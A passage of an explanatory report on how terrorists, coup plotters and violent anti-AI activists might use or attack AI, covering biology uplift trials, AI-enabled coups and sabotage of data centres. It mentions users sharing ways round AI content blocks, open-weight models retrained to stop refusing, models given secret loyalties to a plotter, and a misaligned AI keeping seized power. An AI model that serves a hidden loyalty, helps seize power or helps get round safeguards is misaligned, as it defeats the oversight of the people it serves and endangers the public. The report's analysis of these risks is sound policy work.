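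The draft covers companies that install a restricted model in another country, but not those that let foreigners use the model through a website, app or programming interface. A Chinese developer could therefore still serve customers in Brazil from a data centre in China, which Lutnick's June order would have treated as an export. The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and promises simpler licensing for future open-source exports.

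These exemptions suggest that commerce matters more to Beijing here than preventing misuse, since a foreign criminal could do as much harm through an app as with an installed copy. They would keep Chinese models popular abroad while making it harder for foreigners to get the know-how behind them. The ministry could still use the list to deny foreigners access later, by adding technologies or refusing licences, as China did with rare earth metals during its 2025 trade dispute with the United States.

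## Do terrorist organisations want frontier AI, and can they use it?

Keeping powerful AI away from terrorists is one of the few aims that the United States and China share. How much effort this deserves depends on how many groups would use AI to attempt an attack, how often they would succeed, and how many people each successful attack would kill. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, multiply these three quantities to get the expected harm. They think AI-assisted planning will probably increase both the number of attempts and the success rate, because it gives someone working alone advice that used to require accomplices. They are less sure that it will make attacks deadlier, since attackers would still need the materials and skill to carry out the plan.

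### Why a few willing groups could be enough

*Dark Speculation* (2025) sets out an argument by Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely on AI risk. He argues that hardly anyone both knows how to make a biological weapon and wants to use one, which helps protect against attacks. AI would remove this protection if it taught the skills to people who already want to use such a weapon.

The anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 show what can happen when someone who can make a biological weapon is also willing to use it. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked on anthrax for the US Army. He died before he could stand trial, and some experts doubt the case against him.

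Even modest help from AI could matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five groups attempt a mass-casualty attack in a decade and each has a 1% chance of success, which makes the chance of at least one success about 5%. If AI doubles the number of groups that try and raises each one's chance to 1.4%, the overall chance rises to about 13%. Most groups would still fail, and most terrorists would still have no interest in trying. But an engineered disease can spread far beyond the release site, so one success could kill more people than decades of ordinary terrorism.

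People who take this view also distrust reassuring forecasts. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity predicted that AI would not match top virology teams at solving laboratory problems until after 2030, but tests then found that it already had.

### Why most groups choose simple methods

European countries reported 45 completed, failed or foiled terrorist attacks in 2025, including 15 stabbings, 11 bombings and seven arson attacks, according to Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026). Lone attackers carried out 12 of the 22 completed attacks, nine of them with blades, which are cheap, easy to get and require no training.

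Terrorist groups adopt new technology, but usually after others have made it cheap and reliable. The Council of Europe's *CDCT publishes a report on the emerging patterns of misuse of technology* describes a study of drones and virtual currencies, which found that terrorists weigh cost, effectiveness, accessibility and risk. Drones did well on all four criteria once shops sold them to hobbyists, while biological weapons do badly on all of them. Al-Qaeda spent years on chemical and biological research before and after 2001 but never produced a serious biological weapon.

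Simple methods can also kill as many people as exotic ones. Attackers inspired by Islamic State killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025. The most famous chemical attack by a terrorist group, on the Tokyo underground in 1995, killed 13.

Many groups also have supporters to lose. JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, and al-Shabaab, its affiliate in Somalia, tax people and want to govern them. They often kill civilians, but an epidemic they started would also kill their own fighters and taxpayers, and they could not stop it.

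Terrorists also have to keep their plans secret. In September 2025 Belgian police arrested two young men who had tried to make explosives to attack a public figure. Their internet searches had given them away. A more ambitious project needs more people, equipment and time, and each gives the police another chance to discover it. If information was never the main obstacle, better information will help terrorists less than Karnofsky's argument suggests.

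Both views can be right, because one describes the typical group and the other a rare exception. Most of the evidence on how groups use AI today is about the typical group.

### What groups do with AI now

The UN experts who monitor al-Qaeda and Islamic State found that both had become more skilled with AI by the end of 2025, mainly in propaganda. In their report, published as the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 3 February 2026 from the President of the Security Council* (2026), they judged that this was not "a step change in capability". AI translation lets the groups quickly reach audiences in several languages. They used to need trusted people who spoke those languages.

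The Kurdish news outlet Rudaw described a video in which Islamic State's Afghan branch used an AI-generated newsreader speaking Pashto. Supporters have also made religious chants in the voices of cartoon characters such as SpongeBob SquarePants, and some clips got hundreds of thousands of views before platforms removed them. Colin Clarke, a terrorism researcher, told Rudaw in August 2025 that the group's use of AI was still in its "nascent stages".

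Other extremists do much the same. Europol found them using AI to make deepfakes and memes, run chatbots that promote their ideas, and do preliminary research for attacks. Much of the material was hateful but legal, because most AI tools block requests for openly terrorist content. Users shared instructions for getting round these blocks. In 2024, the far-right social network Gab launched chatbots, including one that imitated Adolf Hitler.

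It is harder to tell whether any of this recruits people. Cosgrove, Livermore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Countering terrorist propaganda in the age of AI* that the time between radicalisation and action has shortened over the past 25 years and that AI could shorten it further. A chatbot might replace the recruiter who used to spend weeks talking to one teenager. But everyone else can produce unlimited content too, so terrorists have to compete for attention. Followers may also respect a group less if they learn that it relies on AI, which the researchers Stephane Baele and Lewys Brace call a "legitimacy hazard". This is a particular problem for religious movements that use AI-generated preaching.

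Terrorist groups could use AI for fraud and fundraising, since it can write convincing appeals for fake charities or imitate a relative's voice. The richest groups have less need of it. JNIM reportedly received about $50 million for a single hostage in 2025, and Chu Hai College's *The UN Thirty-eighth Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026), a summary of the UN experts' report, describes groups that still rely largely on local extortion and taxes. A small cell in Europe has no population to tax, so it has more to gain from AI-assisted fraud.

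A few court cases show individuals using AI to plan violence. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. A federal complaint against his alleged supplier cited records that the bomber had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 intending to kill Queen Elizabeth, had discussed his plan with a chatbot that encouraged him. Neither man belonged to a terrorist organisation. This may be the pattern to expect, because people acting alone have no comrades to consult and so gain the most from a chatbot that answers questions at any hour.

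Armed groups have shown much more interest in drones than in chatbots. Islamic State's West African branch carried out seven drone attacks between January and October 2025, compared with one in all of 2024. AI could eventually help such drones find targets without a pilot, but so far the groups have learned mainly from other people. Kempkey and colleagues describe a similar spread among Mexican cartels, whose drone attacks rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022. They conclude that human skill, such as knowing how to avoid countermeasures, has passed between conflict zones, but AI knowledge has not.

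AI may make the biggest difference to these groups in cyberattacks, which need no laboratory or smuggled materials. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State have both appealed for hackers to join them, and in August 2025 a hacking group called Cyber Jihad Movement pledged allegiance to al-Qaeda's leader. Researchers have yet to confirm a destructive cyberattack by a terrorist organisation. Lack of skill was a large part of the reason, but AI models can now break into well-defended test networks for a few hundred dollars. Terrorists may still have little interest in such attacks, since a power cut frightens people less than a massacre does. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, would bring in money.

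Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, called adoption relatively slow and found that groups had mostly used AI to improve things they already did. UN officials have since sounded more worried. In August 2026, one told the Security Council that Islamic State and its affiliates were using AI-enabled tools for propaganda, recruitment, fundraising and operations (Anadolu, *UN warns ISIS remains 'resilient,' adapting to new technologies*). She did not say what the operations were. The evidence also has a gap that is hard to fill, because a group using AI well to plan an attack would try to hide it.

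### Aum Shinrikyo

The best evidence of what a rich and determined group can do comes from Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that had no AI. The sect, led by Shoko Asahara, believed that an apocalyptic war was coming and came to see mass killing as part of it. In the mid-1990s it had about 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia. Its wealth, estimated at up to $1 billion, came from members' donations and businesses that included computer shops. It also recruited graduates in chemistry, biology and physics from good universities.

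Aum's candidates lost badly in Japan's 1990 election, and the sect turned to weapons that year. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror* describes how members sprayed botulinum toxin from trucks near American bases, the Imperial Palace and the parliament. The toxin was harmless, and nobody noticed the spraying. In 1993 they released anthrax over a Tokyo neighbourhood, where residents complained of the smell but did not fall ill.

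The sect did better with chemical weapons. In June 1994 it released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people, one of whom died years later. On 20 March 1995 it released sarin in the Tokyo underground. The attack injured more than 5,500 people, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Aum had hoped to kill many more, but it rushed the attack because it expected a police raid.

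CNAS's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study led by the former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig, drew on interviews with members of the sect, some of them on death row. Danzig explained the difference between Aum's chemical and biological programmes at the study's launch (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). He said a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but with bacteria "you need to have a hands-on feel", which Aum's chief biologist lacked.

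The sect's organisation made this worse. Asahara could start and pay for a weapons programme without asking anyone, but the same hierarchy distorted his followers' judgement of how it was going. Secrecy confined the work to a trusted inner circle, so Aum chose people for loyalty and could not consult outside experts.

A modern AI model would have eased some of these problems. Aum's scientists could have asked it questions they dared not ask anyone else, and they might have learned early on that their material was harmless. The work would also have needed fewer people, leaving fewer who might talk. But the model could not have given them laboratory practice or removed the danger of accidents. It also would not have made Asahara patient, and he might have ignored its warnings that his plan would fail or switched to a more flattering model.

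Scholars draw different lessons from Aum's failure. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) suggests that killing large numbers of people with biological weapons is much harder than many had claimed, since the sect failed despite its money and dedication. *CNS Issue Brief* (Bleek) stresses that repeated failure did not put Aum off. A group that keeps trying for five years will probably try again with whatever help is available, and had AI been developing as it is now, Aum's members would have had several generations of models to try. The police might not have stopped Aum sooner, since after the Matsumoto attack they first suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims.

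### How much AI helps a beginner

Aum's experience suggests that hands-on skill is the main barrier in biology, and two studies published in February 2026 tested how far AI lowers it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The study was fairly small, with 57 participants, but those who could use AI were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison.

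The AI models often did better alone than the beginners did using them, so the beginners were limiting what the models could achieve. That limit will matter less as models do more of a task without supervision. Safeguards made little difference, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned them to work in a physical laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that model parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Their only training covered safety and, for four hours before the random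 assignment, general AI use.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected AI to double that number, and so had experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions).

| Share completing the central tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
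| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

That is five people out of 76 without AI and four out of 77 with it, so AI made no significant difference. It did seem to help with parts of the work. For example, 69% of people with AI succeeded at keeping human cells alive, compared with 55% without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups found YouTube more useful than any single AI model, which fits Danzig's point about hands-on skill.

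So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial was easier than real life in some respects, because the researchers switched off the models' safety filters and provided the laboratory and materials, which a terrorist would have to obtain in secret. But participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had only eight weeks, while Aum had years.

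Most importantly, the trial tested models from mid-2025. They often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and Hong and colleagues note that newer biology tools already made far fewer such errors. AI has improved enormously since the trial ended in August 2025, and people have become better at using it. The trial is good evidence that models' high scores on written tests did not translate into giving beginners a virologist's skills in summer 2025. It provides little evidence of what beginners could do with a model from December 2026, and nobody has published a trial of the same size with one.

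Developers therefore have to judge the current risk with weaker evidence. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating its leading models as "High" risk in biology as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive proof that they could help a beginner cause severe harm. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the company's lower threshold, which covers known chemical and biological weapons. In November Anthropic judged that its stronger Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Developers also have a commercial interest in these judgements, because crossing a threshold obliges them to add safeguards or delay a release.

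### Open weights, stolen weights and weak safeguards

How a group gets access to AI affects what it would dare to ask. A terrorist who uses a commercial service has to get past its safeguards and leaves a record that the developer can pass to the police. For someone planning a stabbing, the help is hardly worth the risk. An open-weight model on a private computer leaves no such record, and users can retrain it to stop refusing. Aum Shinrikyo, which ran computer shops, could easily have set one up.

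Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so a free model may soon be able to teach a beginner whatever a closed model can teach today. Developers can partly reduce this risk by removing dangerous biology from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained this way still lacked this knowledge after considerable efforts to teach it to them, though they could use it when it was supplied in a prompt. This approach depends on every leading open-weight developer adopting it, including the Chinese ones.

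Stealing a frontier model's weights is probably beyond any terrorist group, and running them would take expensive equipment. The greater danger is that someone else steals them. A spy agency would want to keep its copy secret, but a criminal might sell one, and an employee who objected to the developer's secrecy might post the weights online, where terrorists could download them like anyone else.

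### Keeping AI from people who are hard to deter

Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterring rival states with threats of sabotage, but for terrorists they propose nonproliferation, or keeping the capability out of their hands. Threats of punishment work poorly on people who expect to die in the attack or whom governments are already trying to kill. Some terrorists want retaliation because a harsh response brings them recruits, and Aum wanted the apocalypse to begin.

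Groups that hold territory are easier to deter, because an army can take that territory from them. Governments can also threaten the companies, smugglers and officials who supply a group, since these suppliers usually want to avoid death and prison.

Hendrycks and colleagues base their nonproliferation policy on the controls that governments place on nuclear and chemical materials. It has three parts:

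- **Chips.** Governments would track advanced chips from factory to data centre, inspect stocks, and require features that report a chip's location.
- **Weights.** Developers would guard the files of their most capable models against thieves and disloyal staff.
- **Safeguards.** AI companies would detect and refuse dangerous requests, much as companies that make DNA to order can screen for the sequences of known pathogens. They could also check who their customers are before giving them access to sensitive biology.

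Chip tracking is the least useful of these measures against terrorists. It could stop a group from training a frontier model, which no group is attempting, but running an existing model takes far fewer chips. At 2025 prices, JNIM could have bought about 1,600 H100s with its $50 million ransom. It would struggle to power and hide them in the Sahel, but it could run a capable open-weight model on a small fraction of them or rent computing power from a provider that didn't check its customers.

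Guarding model weights is more useful, but only if they haven't already been published. Safeguards on commercial services will stop careless users and give the police leads, even if determined users get through. Vetting users also has a drawback, because most people who ask detailed questions about viruses are students, doctors and researchers, and some of them work in countries where it is hard to prove who they are.

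Screening DNA orders works whichever AI model the customer used, an advantage that no control on AI has. If terrorists are held back by a lack of materials and practical skill, governments get more protection from controlling laboratory supplies, detecting outbreaks early and making vaccines quickly than from trying to remove knowledge that is already on the internet. Early detection and fast vaccine production would also help against natural diseases, so they would be worth having even if no terrorist ever attempted a biological attack.

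Most terrorists who use AI are making propaganda, but Heath (2026) points out in *Closing the Gap* that governments and AI companies concentrate heavily on catastrophic risks when they assess misuse. Catastrophic misuse is rarer and should not take all the attention. Slow lawmaking also delays the response to propaganda. *Terrorist propaganda is outpacing global efforts to stop it, UN report finds* (Global Issues, 2026) describes an "acceleration gap" between groups that change their methods in weeks and governments that need years to pass a law. Much of the groups' new material is aimed at children on gaming platforms, and filters that block questions about pathogens do not protect them from it.

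## Revolutionary movements, coups and violent opposition to AI

Anyone who wants to seize a country needs soldiers who will fight, officials who will carry out orders and a public that will mostly go along. *AI-enabled coups*, a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published by the research organisation Forethought in April 2025, argues that advanced AI could do much of this work and let a very small group take power. People who attack AI companies usually want nobody to build such a system.

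### Replacing the people a ruler needs

In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson describes two ways to take power illegally. In a military coup, officers order their troops to seize important buildings and announce that they are in charge. In an executive coup, a leader already in office fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists until nobody can stop them. His main example is Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades but had become authoritarian by 2020. He thinks military coups pose little threat to mature democracies and that executive coups are a greater risk.

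Coup plotters depend on many other people, who may refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. If an illegal order had to pass through five officials, each with a 70% chance of obeying, it would get through 17% of the time. If AI systems that always obey replaced three of the officials, that would rise to 49%.

Davidson and his co-authors describe three routes to a coup. A head of state could openly commission AI systems that obey nobody else. Davidson points out that it might be legal under current American law to program military robots to do whatever the commander-in-chief says. Someone who controls a model's training could also give it a secret loyalty, so that it serves its users normally until that person needs it. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to an AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion or hacking, and use it to outmanoeuvre courts, rivals and the press.

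All of these routes favour insiders. A president can commission loyal robots, and the head of an AI company can shape a model's training and use it before anyone else. An insurgent gets the public version months later, at the same time as the government's own analysts. Anthropic and OpenAI already have a mild form of exclusive access through their unreleased models.

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to allow its AI to be used for mass surveillance or autonomous killing, both of which a leader planning an executive coup would want. Nothing in the court record suggests that the Pentagon had such a plan, but the dispute shows that a government's ability to use AI in these ways can depend on a private company's terms of use. A company strong enough to refuse a government could also become a danger.

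### What earlier coups suggest

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) is the standard list of coups. It covers illegal, open attempts by the armed forces or other state elites to remove the sitting leader, and counts an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. This definition excludes a president who dismantles the courts, and would exclude an AI company that seized power. The historical evidence is therefore better for coups by generals than for seizures of power by the people Davidson worries about most.

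Coups are rare but often succeed. In an online analysis, reddylee counts 491 attempts since 1950, or about four for every 100 country-years. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed ones and 281 conspiracies that never reached an attempt between 1945 and early 2026. About 54% of attempted coups succeeded, but the figure falls to 41% when the conspiracies are included. AI might help plotters most at the planning stage, because needing fewer accomplices lowers the risk that one of them will talk.

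Davidson uses *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, to explain how a minority can win a coup. Soldiers do not want to fight each other, so each tries to join the side that seems likely to win. Plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that the generals support them, and the claim looks true when nobody opposes it. A tenth of the army could succeed this way even if most other soldiers preferred the old government, as long as those soldiers did not know that their colleagues felt the same.

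Davidson argues that if 10% of a country's military AI systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis, the 10% would be enough for a coup to succeed. Making an AI stay neutral during a coup would help whoever moved first, even though designers might think neutrality the safest choice.

A coup can fail just because soldiers hesitate. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Legislators got into the building and voted to end martial law within hours, and the special forces commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag them out. Robots that obeyed only Yoon might have prevented the vote.

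No country has such a force yet, but AI is already reducing the number of people a commander depends on, as Maven did for targeting. The 20 or so people still needed for targeting can refuse an order, but a plotter could hand-pick 20 loyalists much more easily than 2,000.

Plotters who seize power may still lose it if people refuse to cooperate. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one after people throughout society turned against it. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could eventually replace those who refuse to cooperate. That would take far more than a few loyal robots, since a country also needs people to run its ports, hospitals and power stations. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the Forethought report argued that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power while having few people left to control it, so a misaligned system could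 easily keep the power for itself.

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, and auditors to search models for secret loyalties. They also want several institutions to have access to the most capable systems, so that no single office monopolises them. However, wider access gives spies and thieves more opportunities.

### Movements outside the state

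Revolutions usually succeed when a regime's own forces stop defending it. In a study of 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that 53% of mainly non-violent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. They attribute this partly to large, peaceful crowds persuading soldiers and officials to change sides. Protesters could not win over an automated army this way, so a government's AI may hurt a popular movement more than the movement's own AI helps it.

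Armed movements have won without frontier AI. Syrian rebels took Damascus in December 2024 after less than two weeks of fighting, using conventional weapons and home-made drones against an army that largely stopped resisting. Like the jihadist groups, insurgents who use AI seem to use it mainly for propaganda, and nobody has shown that a frontier model helped insurgents take territory.

Hacking is the most likely exception. In January 2022 the Cyber Partisans, a small group opposed to the ruler of Belarus, disrupted the state railway's computers to slow the movement of Russian troops. The group had skilled programmers, but a movement without any could soon get similar skills from an open-weight model. The government it was fighting could use the same model to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems.

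### Attacks on AI companies and power lines

Opponents of technology can want very different things. Between 1811 and 1816 the Luddites, English textile workers, smashed knitting frames and looms, mostly to defend their wages and the standards of their trade. They often spared the machines of employers who paid the customary rates, and employers could have satisfied many of them with better pay. Theodore Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1995. He wanted the entire industrial system to collapse, so no concession would have satisfied him.

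Villalobos's *Criminal Complaint* (2026), an FBI agent's affidavit, describes the clearest recent case of violent opposition to AI. It alleges that before dawn on 10 April 2026 Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and set a gate on fire. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt in either incident. Police found kerosene, incendiary devices and a document that discussed "our impending extinction", called on others to kill, and listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors.

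OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reported that state prosecutors charged him with two counts of attempted murder. He pleaded not guilty. In July his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The document is strong evidence of an anti-AI motive, and psychosis would not rule that motive out, but a court has yet to decide what he did and why.

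The motives in two other American cases are unknown. Two days after the petrol bomb, someone in a passing car appeared to fire a shot at Altman's home. Thubron's *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity* reports that police arrested two people for negligent discharge of a gun, which is not an accusation of a planned attack. In June an explosion damaged a substation that supplies data centres in Mesa, Arizona. A grand jury has indicted a 23-year-old man, but KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* (2026) mentions no motive. He may have wanted to stop AI, but the choice of target does not prove it.

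The most harmful attack took place in Berlin on 3 January 2026, when arsonists burned cables on a bridge near the Lichterfelde power station and cut power to about 45,000 households, or roughly 100,000 people. In *Consequences of the Berlin blackout*, Frymark calls it the city's longest power cut since 1945 and notes that it affected 74 care homes. Repairs took until 7 January, in freezing weather. At least two people reportedly died as a result (Brussels Signal, 2026).

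A far-left network called the Vulkangruppe, or Volcano Group, claimed responsibility for the arson in a statement that police considered credible (DW, 2026). AI was only one of its targets. The group blamed the "insatiable" energy demands of AI and other digital technologies and described the arson as self-defence against the destruction of the planet (Computer Weekly, *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure*). It also complained about the power of technology companies (European Pravda, *How terrorists cut off Berlin's power and the lessons to learn*, 2026). The group said that its target was the fossil fuel economy and that it had not set out to cut off people's electricity (Saudi Gazette, 2026).

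The Vulkangruppe's membership is uncertain. Extremists have used the name for about 15 years, including for an attack in March 2024 on power lines serving Tesla's factory near Berlin. *2026 arson attack on the Berlin power grid*, an encyclopedia article, says that a few days after the blackout a Vulkangruppe distanced itself from actions carried out in its name. Some people suspected Russia, but the group that claimed the attack denied Russian involvement. The claim of responsibility is good evidence of what its writers wanted people to believe, but only a trial could establish who lit the fire.

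Vandalism and break-ins have also increased. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reported in September that protesters had wrecked a laboratory and left graffiti urging people to burn data centres. In November, Amsterdam police arrested 150 to 200 people at a Microsoft data centre site. *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent* (Tom's Hardware) says the organisers, who oppose fossil fuels, had planned a peaceful protest, but another group seems to have joined them and broken through the fences.

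Most opposition to data centres is lawful, and an arrest does not prove that a protester broke the law. Morales (2026), in *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far*, found that most of the people arrested at American protests by early August had behaved peacefully, and that many had broken only minor rules. Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, report that local officials have also received threats. Reports of growing unrest can include acts as different as speaking for too long at a council meeting and threatening a councillor's family.

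### The argument over sabotage

The argument for sabotage is strongest for someone who thinks AI might kill everyone. If there is a 10% chance that AI will kill all eight billion people, the expected death toll is 800 million. By this reasoning, an attack that reduced the risk by one part in a million would save 800 lives on average, far more people than most attacks would kill. The environmental version of the argument, used in the Berlin statement, replaces human extinction with the destruction of the planet. People who fear job losses or mass surveillance can argue that lawful protest will come too late, because companies are making irreversible changes and governments are siding with the companies.

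The Swedish writer Andreas Malm makes a more moderate case in *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021), a book about fossil fuels. He argues that activists should damage property but never hurt people, because property damage makes investment riskier and a radical wing makes moderates look more reasonable to governments. Some evidence supports the second point. In online experiments that Brent Simpson and colleagues published in 2022, people became more supportive of a moderate group after reading about a group in the same movement that used radical tactics.

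Real violence seems to have worked less well. The political scientist Omar Wasow studied American protests of the 1960s and found that violent ones pushed white voters towards the Republicans and may have decided the 1968 presidential election, while non-violent ones helped the civil rights movement. An attack meant to prevent extinction could also backfire, perhaps by turning the public against a treaty. If it raised the risk of extinction by one in a million, the expected toll by the same arithmetic would be about 8,000 lives. The number of lives at stake therefore doesn't show whether an attack would help or do harm.

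Sabotage also does little to slow AI. The explosion in Mesa caused $150,000 of damage, about 0.0005% of the estimated price of OpenAI's Abilene site. Killing an executive would leave the company's models, chips and researchers in place, and its competitors would carry on. A coordinated campaign against the grid could slow AI more, but as in Berlin it would mostly hurt people who have nothing to do with AI, including many frail people at home who lack the backup power that data centres have.

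Lawful opposition has blocked or delayed far more data-centre projects than arson has. Opponents blocked or delayed at least 36 American projects between May 2024 and June 2025, according to a Data Center Watch count cited in The Executive Brief's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts stoked US data-centre backlash over electricity prices*. Texas's governor, Greg Abbott, says his new rules have stopped about 1,800, though developers might never have built many of those anyway, and some will build elsewhere.

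Groups that want to halt AI generally reject violence. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt to frontier training, condemned the attack on Altman's home. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from a former member of the protest group Stop AI. Stop AI said that he had renounced non-violence and assaulted another member, and that it had warned the police and the AI companies about him. Yudkowsky thinks governments should be ready to enforce a halt by force, but he opposes violence by individuals because it would not stop everyone else from building superintelligence. These views are consistent, since a treaty could bind every major developer in a way that individual attacks could not, but a frightened reader might miss the distinction.

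Violence also gives companies and governments a reason to watch peaceful critics. Krištopaitytė (2026) reported in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* that the company was building a system for this purpose. A company whose executives may be on a list of targets has good reason to look for threats. But if it also kept records on people who only write articles or attend marches, some would stop, and the public would lose part of the debate that might lead to a treaty.

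### Did China create the opposition to data centres?

China would gain if Americans stopped building data centres, because the American lead in AI rests largely on compute. People linked to China have tried to encourage opposition to them. In June 2026 OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) described a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China. Their users wrote requests in Chinese and posed as Americans of various backgrounds. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked the accounts to a Chinese government contractor. The users had ChatGPT draw comic strips about electricity prices, which then appeared on X beside links to genuine news stories.

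On 28 August X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Only 200 of them had been posting about data centres in a way X considered potentially manipulative, according to its statement in Alabama Daily News (2026). At least two of X's example images had also appeared in OpenAI's June report (TechSpot, 2026). The two companies may therefore have found parts of the same campaign, so X's announcement adds less new evidence than it seems to. Both companies also have an interest in the debate, because OpenAI needs more data centres and Elon Musk controls both X and the owner of the Colossus 2 data centre.

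Neither announcement showed that the posts changed many minds. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of meaningful influence. Graphika, a social media analysis company, had tracked the opposition for a year and, with two exceptions, seen no organised or large-scale foreign campaign, according to *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, the researcher Renée DiResta concludes that China is exploiting real worries about electricity, water and who benefits from AI, much as Russian trolls exploited American arguments about race.

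Polling supports that view. In a University of Pennsylvania survey in early August, 61% of Americans said they opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 points from the survey's earlier figure. The 200 accounts probably did not cause much of that rise. According to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*, Abbott, a Republican who had welcomed data centres, says he changed his mind after listening to Texans and that China had nothing to do with it. Even Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) describes home-grown opposition as "very real".

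### Calling critics terrorists or enemy agents

Some politicians and companies claim much more about China's role than the evidence supports. Senator Dave McCormick said of China's part in the debate that "they want us to lose" (Deseret News, 2026). Senator Tommy Tuberville, who was running for governor of Alabama, also blamed Chinese propaganda for some of the opposition. The investor Kevin O'Leary made a similar claim about the campaign against his data centre in Utah. Critics quoted in Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reply that the industry is using China to distract from local complaints. If a developer persuades a council that residents are repeating enemy propaganda, the developer can avoid explaining how the project will affect their electricity bills.

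The word "terrorist" also has legal consequences. American law defines domestic terrorism but has no general crime of that name, so prosecutors bring other charges and can ask for a longer sentence under a terrorism enhancement. In 2021 a federal judge applied one when sentencing Jessica Reznicek to eight years in prison for damaging an oil pipeline, though nobody was hurt.

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the US attorney in the Altman case said prosecutors would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that its purpose was to change public policy or coerce officials. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* omitted this condition and reported that federal authorities were already calling the attack terrorism. A court may eventually find that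 it was, but that finding would apply only to the attacker, not to everyone who shares his fear of extinction.

Governments have gone further with the other accusation, that critics are under foreign influence. Russia's 2012 "foreign agents" law first covered organisations that received money from abroad, and by 2022 it could apply to anyone the authorities considered to be under foreign influence. A leader attempting an executive coup could use a similar law against critics of AI surveillance, who would be among the first to notice the attempt. An honest government can avoid the same abuse by publishing its evidence about particular accounts and crimes, and answering everyone else's objections on their merits.
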